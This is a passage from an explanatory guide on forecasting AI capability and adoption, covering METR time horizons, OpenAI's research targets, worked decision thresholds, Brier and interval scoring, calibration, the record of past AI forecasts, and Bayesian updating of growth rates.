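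The percentage also depends on which projects are counted. Suppose 1,000 projects were running when Gartner made its prediction in June 2025, and companies cancel 450 of them by the end of 2027. In that time, companies also start 3,000 more and cancel 600 of those. The cancellation rate is 45% for the original projects but 26% for all of them, so Gartner's prediction would be correct only for the original projects. Newer projects have had less time to fail, so including them lowers the rate when the number of projects is growing quickly.

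The list of causes also makes the prediction harder to test, since a company may cancel a project because its sponsor left but blame the cost. Cyprus Mail's version mentions costs and business value but omits risk controls, so a project that ended over a security problem would count under Gartner's wording but not the newspaper's. Anyone testing such a prediction should copy the original wording and either drop the causes or forecast them separately.

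Gartner's other prediction is harder to make testable. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* reports it as agentic AI autonomously handling at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028, while a summary on Longterm Wiki says 15%, up from 0% in 2024. The main problem is that nobody counts work decisions, but "by 2028" is also ambiguous, since it could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

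Suppose the staff of an office make 1,000 decisions a day, and the office then has an agent sort the 10,000 emails it receives each day. If sorting each email counts as a decision, agents now make 91% of the office's decisions, although nobody's job has changed much. If choosing a supplier counts for more than filing an email, someone has to specify how much more. In 2024, banks' software was already blocking suspicious card payments without human approval, so the 0% for that year is right only if "agentic" excludes such software. The prediction doesn't include a definition that would settle this.

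A company can keep the idea but replace "decisions" with something it already records. For example, it could predict the share of refund requests under $200 that an AI agent will approve or reject in December 2028 without an employee opening the file, as shown in the refund system's log.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". The date is precise, but OpenAI gives it as a target, without a probability, and the description is too vague to settle whether the target has been met.

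On a loose reading, which requires only progress on deep learning under human supervision, OpenAI has already succeeded, 16 months early. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6.2 Astra developed some of their ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that one of them credited Codex with key insights. On a strict reading, an automated researcher would have to choose its own questions and judge its own results, and the evidence that AI can do this is weak. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

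OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", on time and by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate, so completing one few-day task could be enough to satisfy it. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. Both can be true, but a business that took "intern" to mean a dependable junior employee would have been misled.

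OpenAI's safety findings are another possible source. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A forecaster could predict that by March 2028 OpenAI will publish a finding that a model meets the next threshold, Critical. Such a finding would be dated and documented, but OpenAI sets the thresholds and decides when a model has met them.

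The version below uses OpenAI's success rates instead:

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without human intervention |
| Population | Tasks delegated by OpenAI's researchers that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours |
| Threshold | At least 80%, as first published |
| Date | Tasks from 1 January to 31 March 2028 |
| Source | A report that OpenAI publishes by 30 September 2028 |
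| Probability | 35% |
| If the figure is missing | Void, including when OpenAI has changed its method and gives no figure comparable with October 2026 |

The probability comes from two rough extrapolations. Extending the growth in the 50% horizon, assuming the success curve stays as steep as it was in October, gives a success rate of about 70% in early 2028. Extending the rise from 13% to 35% on these tasks directly, in log-odds, gives about 90%, so reaching 80% would be about an even bet. There are two reasons to go below 50%. If one request in ten is impossible as written, agents have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and researchers will probably keep delegating harder work as agents improve.

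The rewritten version is narrower than OpenAI's target. An agent could pass while people still supplied every research idea, and one that needed a single correction per task would fail even though OpenAI's description allows supervision. Still, a system that can't reliably finish a day's work could hardly be called a researcher, so a result well below 80% would be good evidence that OpenAI had missed its target in any sense that matters to a business.

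### Choosing thresholds that change a decision

A round number such as "half of all tasks" is useful only if the manager would act differently above it than below it. The company with the contractor has enough staff for half of the eight-hour jobs, so it can do without the contractor only if agents complete the other half. Its threshold is therefore 50%, and a forecast of whether agents will reach 80% would not affect the contract.

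The contract also determines how precise the probability has to be. In January 2027 the company can sign for three years at $300,000 a year, or $900,000 in total, or it can renew annually at $360,000. If the December 2027 test goes well, it will do the work itself in 2028 and 2029 for $200,000 a year. With annual renewals, the three years cost $760,000 if agents reach the threshold and $1,080,000 if they don't. The two options cost the same on average when:

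760,000 × p + 1,080,000 × (1 − p) = 900,000

This gives p = 56%. Above that, annual renewal is cheaper on average. The company doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 70% or 90%, since it would renew annually either way, but it is worth some effort to find out whether it is 45% or 65%.

The prediction's date should also depend on the decision. If the contractor needs three months' notice, a result in December is too late to prevent a renewal on 1 January. The company would have to negotiate a shorter notice period or make the prediction about its September test instead.

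### From a trend to a probability

The company can calculate its probability from a starting horizon, a doubling time and a spread. Suppose its agents currently do as well on its jobs as OpenAI's agents did on research tasks in October 2026, when a rough fit to OpenAI's figures put the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours. Completing half of the eight-hour jobs means reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours:

doublings needed = log2(8 / 2.2) = 1.86

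At five months per doubling, the pace implied by the same fit, the company can expect 2.8 doublings in the 14 months from the end of October 2026 to 31 December 2027. That is 0.94 more than the threshold requires, a margin of nearly five months. If the actual number of doublings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the threshold is 0.94 standard deviations below the expected value, and the chance of reaching it is 83%.

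This is too confident, because a standard deviation of one doubling covers little besides ordinary variation over 14 months. The five-month doubling time comes from only seven months of data, March to October. Allowing for error in the trend, as a prediction interval should, raises the standard deviation to about 1.9 doublings and lowers the probability to 69%.

Other errors are harder to quantify. Some of OpenAI's improvement may reflect the choice of tasks, which would make the true doubling time longer than five months. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI development may have sped up. According to Infobae, METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Taking off a few points to reach 65% is a reasonable judgement.

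The starting value matters more than any of these adjustments. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 in METR's horizons. If the company's real starting horizon is shorter than OpenAI's by that factor, it is about 57 minutes, and the probability falls from 69% to 44%. That is below 56%, the point at which the three-year contract becomes the better choice. The company should therefore run its own test before signing either contract, instead of relying on OpenAI's figure.

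#### The same question at 80% success

Suppose the company can't spare any staff for the contractor's work and needs agents to complete 80% of the eight-hour jobs. The answer then depends mostly on how the forecaster interprets OpenAI's data. The spread in the table is still one doubling.

| Reading of OpenAI's data | 80% horizon, October 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Doublings expected | Chance of reaching 8 hours |
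| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate curve for each month | 16 minutes | 19 months | 4.9 | 0.7 | under 0.1% |
| Same start, central assumption for growth | 16 minutes | 7 months | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| Equally steep curves in both months | 28 minutes | 3.5 months | 4.1 | 4.0 | 46% |

The wider spread of 1.9 doublings raises these chances to about 1%, 6% and 48%. With weights of 25%, 60% and 15%, the combined probability is 11%, compared with 69% for the 50% level. The 11% depends heavily on the last row's weight. Doubling that weight to 30%, and cutting the middle row's to 45%, would give 17%.

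At 80% success, a one-hour job is a more realistic target. Going from 16 minutes to an hour takes 1.9 doublings, about the same as going from 2.2 hours to eight. If the doubling time is seven months, the chance of reaching one hour by the end of 2027 is slightly better than even. A company that needs this level of reliability can therefore plan to use agents for its one-hour jobs while people still do the eight-hour jobs.

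### A ladder of thresholds

A single threshold doesn't show how close the forecast was. The prediction fails whether agents complete 49% of the eight-hour jobs or 5%. A ladder addresses this with a set of predictions about the same quantity at increasing thresholds. The ladder below is for the company's 50% horizon at the end of 2027. It uses an expected growth of 2.8 doublings and a standard deviation of 1.9, before any further discount.

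| 50% horizon of at least | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 85% |
| 8 hours | 69% |
| 16 hours | 49% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

Subtracting the probabilities in neighbouring rows gives the chance that the horizon falls between them. For example, the chance of a horizon between 8 and 16 hours is 20%. Subtracting also helps catch inconsistencies between probabilities that were guessed separately. If a manager put 60% on reaching 8 hours and later put 65% on reaching 16 hours, the chance of a horizon between the two would be minus 5%, which is impossible.

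The same check works for dates and success rates. On these assumptions, the chance of reaching eight hours by 30 June 2027 is 41%. It can't be higher than the 69% for December, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. This holds only for predictions about whether something happens *by* a date. The share of firms using AI *on* a date can fall, so a prediction about that share can have a lower probability for a later date. On the same eight-hour jobs, reaching 80% success can't be more likely than reaching 50%.

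Deployment also belongs on the ladder if it depends on capability. The importer's 15% chance of having agents prepare most of its declarations has to be below the 55% chance that any agent is good enough. If a forecaster lowers the 15% after a disappointing pilot, she should ask whether the pilot is also a reason to change the 55%.

### When to make a prediction conditional

Some events would change the whole forecast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI systems well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki also thinks that AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A forecast that averages the outcomes with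 and without these limits may describe neither well.

A conditional prediction separates them: "If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not all publicly committed to such a limit by 30 June 2027, METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 160 hours by 31 December 2027." If all three have committed, the prediction is void. The condition must be defined as carefully as the outcome. "Such a limit" would have to mean a published number and a promise not to train a model beyond it, because otherwise a joint statement in favour of caution would be enough to void the prediction.

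The conditional probabilities also have to agree with the overall one. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to a commitment by all three companies. She gives METR's horizon an 82% chance of reaching 160 hours without a commitment and 65% with one, since models that had already finished training would still come out. Then:

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.80

That matches the 80% from the baseline projection. If it didn't, she would have to change one of the numbers.

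A condition is worth adding when the manager controls it or would act differently depending on whether it holds. "If we give the agent write access to the billing system, it will cause fewer than five incorrect invoices a month" helps her decide whether to grant that access. But such a prediction doesn't show what the access causes. Managers tend to open the simplest systems to agents first, and a low error rate there is weak evidence of how agents would perform in the others.

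A conditional prediction is rarely useful if its condition is unlikely. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the prediction will almost certainly be void and the forecaster will learn nothing from it. A condition that nearly repeats the outcome is just as useless, as in "if agents become good enough to handle our claims, they will handle our claims correctly".

### Eight model predictions

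The probabilities below are illustrative. The second, third and fourth rows assume a company that starts from OpenAI's October 2026 success rates, and a real company should substitute its own. Predictions about METR use its central estimate as first published, on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 or a successor that METR describes as comparable. A published lower bound above the threshold counts as a success. A prediction is void if its source publishes nothing suitable within six months of the date.

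Several of these predictions depend on the same trend, so they will tend to be right or wrong together. Getting seven out of eight right would therefore be weaker evidence of good forecasting than getting seven out of eight unrelated predictions right.

| Prediction | Source | Probability and reasoning | Decision it informs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 30 June 2027, METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 80 hours | METR's website | 70%. The baseline projection gives 75%, but its starting value is a rounded press figure | Whether to add two-week jobs to the company's own tests |
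| In the December 2027 test, an agent completes at least 50% of the company's eight-hour jobs unaided | The company's test report | 65%. The trend gives 69%, less a few points for changes in what OpenAI's staff delegate | Whether to sign the contractor for one year or three |
| In the same test, an agent completes at least 80% of one-hour jobs unaided | The company's test report | 50%. This takes 1.9 doublings, and about 2.0 are likely at seven months each | Whether to fill a vacancy in the team that does short jobs |
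| In the last quarter of 2027, staff step in at most half as often per four-to-eight-hour job as a year earlier | Logs of the agent's sessions | 60%. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell 39% in four months, but an ordinary firm will be slower and may delegate harder jobs | How many agents one employee should supervise |
| From January to March 2028, OpenAI's agents complete at least 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided | OpenAI's reports on research acceleration | 35%. Extrapolations give success rates of 70% to 90%, but faulty requests and harder tasks would lower them | Whether a software firm should plan for competitors to release products faster |
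| By 30 June 2028, at least 35% of US employer businesses report using AI in the previous two weeks | The Census Bureau's business survey | 75%. A straight line from the past year reaches about 39%, but the Bureau may change the question again | How many salespeople a supplier of AI software should hire |
| In December 2028, agents prepare most of the importer's customs declarations, and a clerk checks each one | The importer's shipping records | 15%. The agent must be capable, available, affordable, authorised and integrated | Whether to train a successor for a clerk who is about to retire |
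| By 31 December 2028, METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 2,000 hours | METR's website | 60%. The baseline gives 62%, with a small discount for the difficulty of estimating human times on such long tasks | Whether to sign contracts for large software projects that run beyond 2029 |

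## Scoring forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

The December 2027 test report will show whether agents finished half of the eight-hour jobs, which the manager gave a 65% chance. One outcome can't show whether 65% was a good estimate, because neither result would be surprising. But over many predictions, she can use a scoring rule to compare her probabilities with another forecaster's or a simple trend line's.

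### Two scores for yes-or-no predictions

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If agents pass the test, the manager scores (0.65 − 1)², or 0.12, and if they fail, she scores 0.65², or 0.42. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33, according to Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public.

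The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better, but the penalty for being confident and wrong is much larger.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
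| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance instead of 90% and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is a fifth higher, but the logarithmic score is twice as high. A forecast of 100% would make the logarithmic score infinite. The Brier score is more practical for a small company's records because one careless forecast can't outweigh all the others.

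Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating what she really believes. If she believes the chance is q but states p, her expected Brier score is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The probability she states affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. The slope of the expected logarithmic score is (p − q) / (p × (1 − p)), which is also zero only when p equals q.

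Scoring by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome doesn't encourage honest forecasts. A manager who believes an event is 65% likely would expect an average difference of 0.455 if she reported 65%, but only 0.35 if she reported 100%. A company that based bonuses on this score would teach its managers to claim certainty.

### Calibration and luck

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a quarter of a company's pilot projects succeed, someone who says 25% for every pilot is calibrated but can't help the company choose between them. The Brier score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

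Separating skill from luck takes many predictions. If the eight model predictions in the previous section had exactly the right probabilities, their expected Brier score would be 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Even if the eight outcomes were independent, a forecaster who gave the right probabilities would score worse than 0.25 about 22% of the time.

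Correlation makes the problem worse. If every pair among n forecasts has a correlation of r between their scores, the average is only as informative as this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twelve forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent forecasts. A consultant who got ten of twelve AI predictions right may therefore have made little more than one good guess, that progress would be fast.

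Larger records also leave room for doubt. In 2023, Metaculus responded to a critic who had called its community's AI forecasts near chance, reporting that they had an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community's score was therefore about what perfect calibration would produce, although the simulation treated the 64 questions as independent.

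### Scoring a range

Many forecasts come as a range instead of a probability. Epidemiologists had to score a lot of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the logarithmic score doesn't work for ranges because it needs a full probability distribution. The interval score, which *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* sets out, needs only the two ends:

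score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds the same penalty as ten units of width. The baseline projection gave an 80% range of 100 to 1,600 hours for METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2027, which is four doublings wide. The table compares it with a bolder range half as wide, with everything measured in doublings.

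| METR reports | Score for 100 to 1,600 hours | Score for 200 to 800 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 hours | 4 | 2 |
| 100 hours | 4 | 12 |
| 50 hours | 14 | 22 |

This score also rewards forecasters for giving the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end slightly adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much if the outcome is above the range. The two effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above the upper end, which is what the upper end of an 80% range should mean.

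A ladder of thresholds is even simpler to score. Its score is the average of the Brier scores of its rungs. The ladder in the previous section gave probabilities of 85%, 69%, 49% and 23% for horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 40 hours. If the company measures a 12-hour horizon, the ladder scores 0.10.

### The forecast to beat

A forecast's score means little unless you compare it with another forecast's score on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. The natural comparison is a simple extrapolation, which takes a few minutes of arithmetic and which many experts fail to beat.

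In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Individual participants did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple algorithms, so the trend algorithm may be easier to beat in AI.

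The manager can test her judgement by recording the trend's probability beside hers. For the eight-hour jobs, the trend implied 69%, and she lowered it to 65%. Her Brier score will be 0.026 worse for the adjustment if agents pass, and 0.054 better if they fail. After a few dozen such adjustments, she will have some idea of whether they help.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* against trusting claims that AI models forecast as well as people. Tests on past questions can leak the answers, for instance if the model's training data includes later news, and good results on test questions may not carry over to real ones. A business that wants to use a model for forecasting can test it more safely by scoring it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

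### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) forecast three benchmark scores for January 2026. It extended a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and used an S-curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. Around the same time, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the survey's median forecasts and the end-of-2025 results used here to check both sets of forecasts. The misses in brackets are the outcome minus the forecast.

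| Benchmark | Line and S-curve | Survey median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 87% (−6) | 88% (−7) | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% (+16) | 62% (+20) | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 (+0.40) | 1.1 (+0.03) | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | none | 60% (+13) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | none | 40% (+1) | 40.7% |

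The first two figures in the second column assume that developers work hard on the agent's tools and prompts. With a basic setup, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. They had no data from well-tuned agents for RE-Bench, which explains part of the miss on that benchmark. The RE-Bench outcome also covers only five of its seven tasks. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the new practice of letting models reason for longer.

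In tests on past data, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points. On the two real percentage forecasts, it was 12 points (the root mean square of 6 and 16). Two forecasts are too few to show much, but a larger error at eleven months is unsurprising, since some of the tests looked only about two months ahead.

They gave honest but very wide ranges for their date forecasts. For example, they expected agents to match the human experts' score on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents matched it about a year before the central date, which was within the range, but no business could plan around a range of almost eight years.

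The survey's miss on Cybench had avoidable causes. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, a forecast of 88% could come true only if one agent solved more problems than the 87% that all the models in Epoch AI's runs had solved between them.

### Expert panels

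The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the results that occurred, and subject experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.69.

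A newer panel may be repeating the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 on the longest 80% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure for the same model, four hours, is rounder and probably less exact.)

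The public's median was therefore already too low, with almost eight months to go. The experts' median of 3.4 hours implied a doubling time of about seven months, the pace in METR's first paper. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. The year isn't over, but in November the press put the 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, it is ten hours, almost three times the experts' median.

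The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so their two medians imply that each doubling will take more than two years from 2027 on. They might have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely they answered the two questions separately and never compared their answers.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be scored yet. For AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. On one Metaculus question about general AI, the median date has moved later while benchmark scores rose. As Epoch AI points out, these may be consistent, because someone who expects benchmark scores to rise quickly can doubt that they measure progress towards general AI. In the AI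 Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks therefore helps little in choosing between 2032 and 2050 as the date for general AI.

### AI 2027 and its pace

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made unusually many checkable claims. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 50%, progress would take twice as long as the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but it took six months, until October, which is a pace of about a third.

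The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The largest benchmark miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

METR's 80% horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of the project's own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. The 1.04 result may not last, because growth speeds up in the model. Actual progress can match it early on and still fall far behind a year later. At the scenario's speed, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. The 50% horizon was about 40 hours in November, and an agent's 80% horizon can't exceed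 its 50% horizon.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because the graders had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on practical effects?

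How benchmark forecasts turned out depended on who made them, although a popular summary of this record is that forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate what AI will do in practice. The institute's panels were too low on every benchmark described here. The AI Digest's respondents, most of whom had worked in or studied AI, were close on three of five benchmarks and too low on two. AI 2027 was too high on SWE-bench Verified.

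The second half fails for revenue:

| Practical outcome | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 (survey) | 2% | about 0.6% |

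Some of the survey's error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure, a forecast that revenue would triple would have been too low, at $19 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasts of AI's effect on work have been too high. AI 2027 overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, mainly because its starting estimate for early 2025 was too high. In McKinsey's survey, more than twice as many firms expected AI to reduce their workforce as later reported that it had. Naam found workplace horizons far below what benchmarks imply. A contributor to the AI Futures Project's blog cites a similar METR result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose implied horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when software maintainers, rather than an automatic grader, judged its work.

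Customers have paid for AI faster than forecasters expected, but AI has changed jobs and output more slowly than they expected. Companies therefore risk underestimating their software bills and overestimating their savings on staff.

This sample is small and selective. Most of the outcomes come from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified appears in three of the cases, so one surprise on that benchmark counts several times. Questions about whether AI will do something by a certain date can resolve early only if the answer is yes, which makes cautious forecasters look worse at first. The benchmarks are also the popular ones, where companies work hardest to raise their scores.

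Several forecasters also grade themselves. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It publishes a reason for every grade, but its predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Most of its misses got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year.

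### How much to widen a range

Since the misses fall on both sides, a forecaster can correct for them by widening her ranges, but not by shifting every estimate up or down. The AI Digest survey, which let respondents add an 80% range to each forecast, gives an idea of how much wider to make them. When Epoch AI's figures are pooled, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 65% of the time for revenue and public concern, and 58% for revenue alone.

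If errors follow a normal distribution, a true 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre. A range that contains the outcome only 65% of the time extends 0.935, so it should have been 1.28/0.935, or 1.37 times as wide. The same calculation gives a factor for any past record:

| Share of past 80% ranges that contained the outcome | Multiply the width by |
| --- | --- |
| 80% or more | 1.0 |
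| 70% | 1.24 |
| 65% | 1.37 |
| 58% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

A reasonable rule is to leave benchmark ranges unchanged for forecasts up to a year ahead and to multiply their width by 1.24 beyond that. The 1.24 is a judgement, but it matches the result for the survey's worst benchmark, Cybench, where 70% of ranges contained the outcome. It is also close to Pimpale and colleagues' ratio of real to tested errors, about 1.27. Better defaults are 1.37 for a company's own results and 1.6 for spending or revenue. A forecaster should widen ranges for horizons and revenue on a logarithmic scale to keep the centre in place.

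For METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2028, the rule widens the 80% range from 440–24,000 hours to about 270–39,000. The chance of reaching 2,000 hours falls only from 62% to 60%, because that threshold is close to the median. For the company's eight-hour jobs, multiplying the standard deviation of 1.9 doublings by 1.37 lowers the trend-based probability from 69% to 64%, about what the manager chose by judgement. The chance of a 40-hour horizon in the same test rises from 23% to 30%, so widening the range can also raise the probability assigned to an ambitious outcome.

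As the company collects results, it should gradually replace the survey's record with its own. One way is to treat the 65% as if it came from 20 earlier forecasts, 13 of them successful. If six of the company's first ten ranges contain the outcome, the combined record is 19 out of 30, or 63%, and the factor rises slightly to 1.42. If nearly all the misses are on the same side, though, the company should move the centre of its forecasts before widening them further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes such a case, in which new models beat the author's expectations and their successors did so again a few months later.

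## When and how to revise a forecast

A company that makes a forecast in December 2026 will see several new models, new METR measurements and four rounds of its own test results by the end of 2027. The manager has to revise her probabilities to avoid planning with old data, but if she revises them after every headline, they will mostly follow noise. She needs a list, written in advance, of what should make her recalculate, and a rule for how much to change her probabilities when she does.

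### Updating the growth rate

The standard Bayesian rule is to average the old estimate and the new evidence, weighting each by its precision. Precision is one divided by the square of the spread (the standard deviation):

new estimate = (g0/s0² + g1/s1²) / (1/s0² + 1/s1²)

Here g0 is the old growth rate in doublings per year and s0 is its spread, and g1 and s1 are the same quantities for the new evidence.

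Suppose a forecaster starts from 3.0 doublings a year, the pace in the baseline projection, with a spread of 0.8. Over the next half-year METR's horizon doubles once, which implies 2.0 doublings a year, with a spread of 1.4. The precisions are 1.56 and 0.51, so the old estimate gets about three-quarters of the weight:

(3.0 × 1.56 + 2.0 × 0.51) / (1.56 + 0.51) = 2.75

At 3.0 doublings a year, the horizon grows 64-fold in two years. At 2.75, it grows about 45-fold.

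A forecast for a fixed date falls further, because the horizon after six months is also lower than expected. The forecaster started from a horizon of 40 hours and expected it to reach 113 after six months, but it reached only 80. Starting from 80 hours with 18 months to go, she lowers her forecast for the end of the two years from about 2,560 hours to about 1,400.

The spread of 1.4 doublings a year comes from the baseline's volatility of one doubling a year. Over half a year, random shocks move the horizon by about 0.71 doublings, which is equivalent to 1.4 a year. This ignores measurement error. If each of the two measurements has an independent error of 0.6 doublings, the spread rises to 2.2 and the estimate moves only to 2.88. The right values are probably between these two cases, because measurements on the same task suite share some of their error. With the same independent errors over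 a single month, the spread would be almost 11 doublings a year, and the new evidence would get about half a percent of the weight.

The new evidence must not already be part of the old estimate, or the forecaster counts it twice. The rule also assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes, so it reacts slowly. Four half-years in a row at 2.0 doublings a year would lower the estimate only to 2.43. A forecaster who thinks the underlying rate can drift by about 0.5 doublings a year in any six months should add 0.5² to the variance of her old estimate before each update. The same four half-years would then lower the estimate to 2.23.

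### A noisy point or a new slope

A new measurement is surprising only if it falls outside the range the forecaster expected. In the example, shocks contribute a variance of 0.5 over six months, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes 0.16, and the two measurements contribute 0.72. The standard deviation is therefore 1.17 doublings, and the 80% range around 113 hours runs from 40 to 320 hours. Even a measurement showing no growth would be at the edge of this range.

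One measurement in ten will be above such a range by chance. Two in a row are much better evidence that growth has sped up, provided the forecaster restarts the forecast from the first high measurement before judging the second. Without the restart, a single jump would leave every later model above the old line, even if growth had returned to its old pace. If growth has sped up, the gap between new models and the old line will keep widening.

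A one-off jump can be hard to tell apart from a change of slope, as Anthropic's test scores show. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez says Ord adjusts for the one-off jump that usually comes with a much larger training run, such as the one behind Claude Mythos Preview. After that adjustment, Ord puts Anthropic's progress at about 1.4 times the old pace, compared with METR's 1.9. Zvi replies in TheZvi that a single jump explains only the public models, because later, unreleased models kept pulling ahead. That favours a change of slope, though a few models from one company are too little evidence to settle the question.

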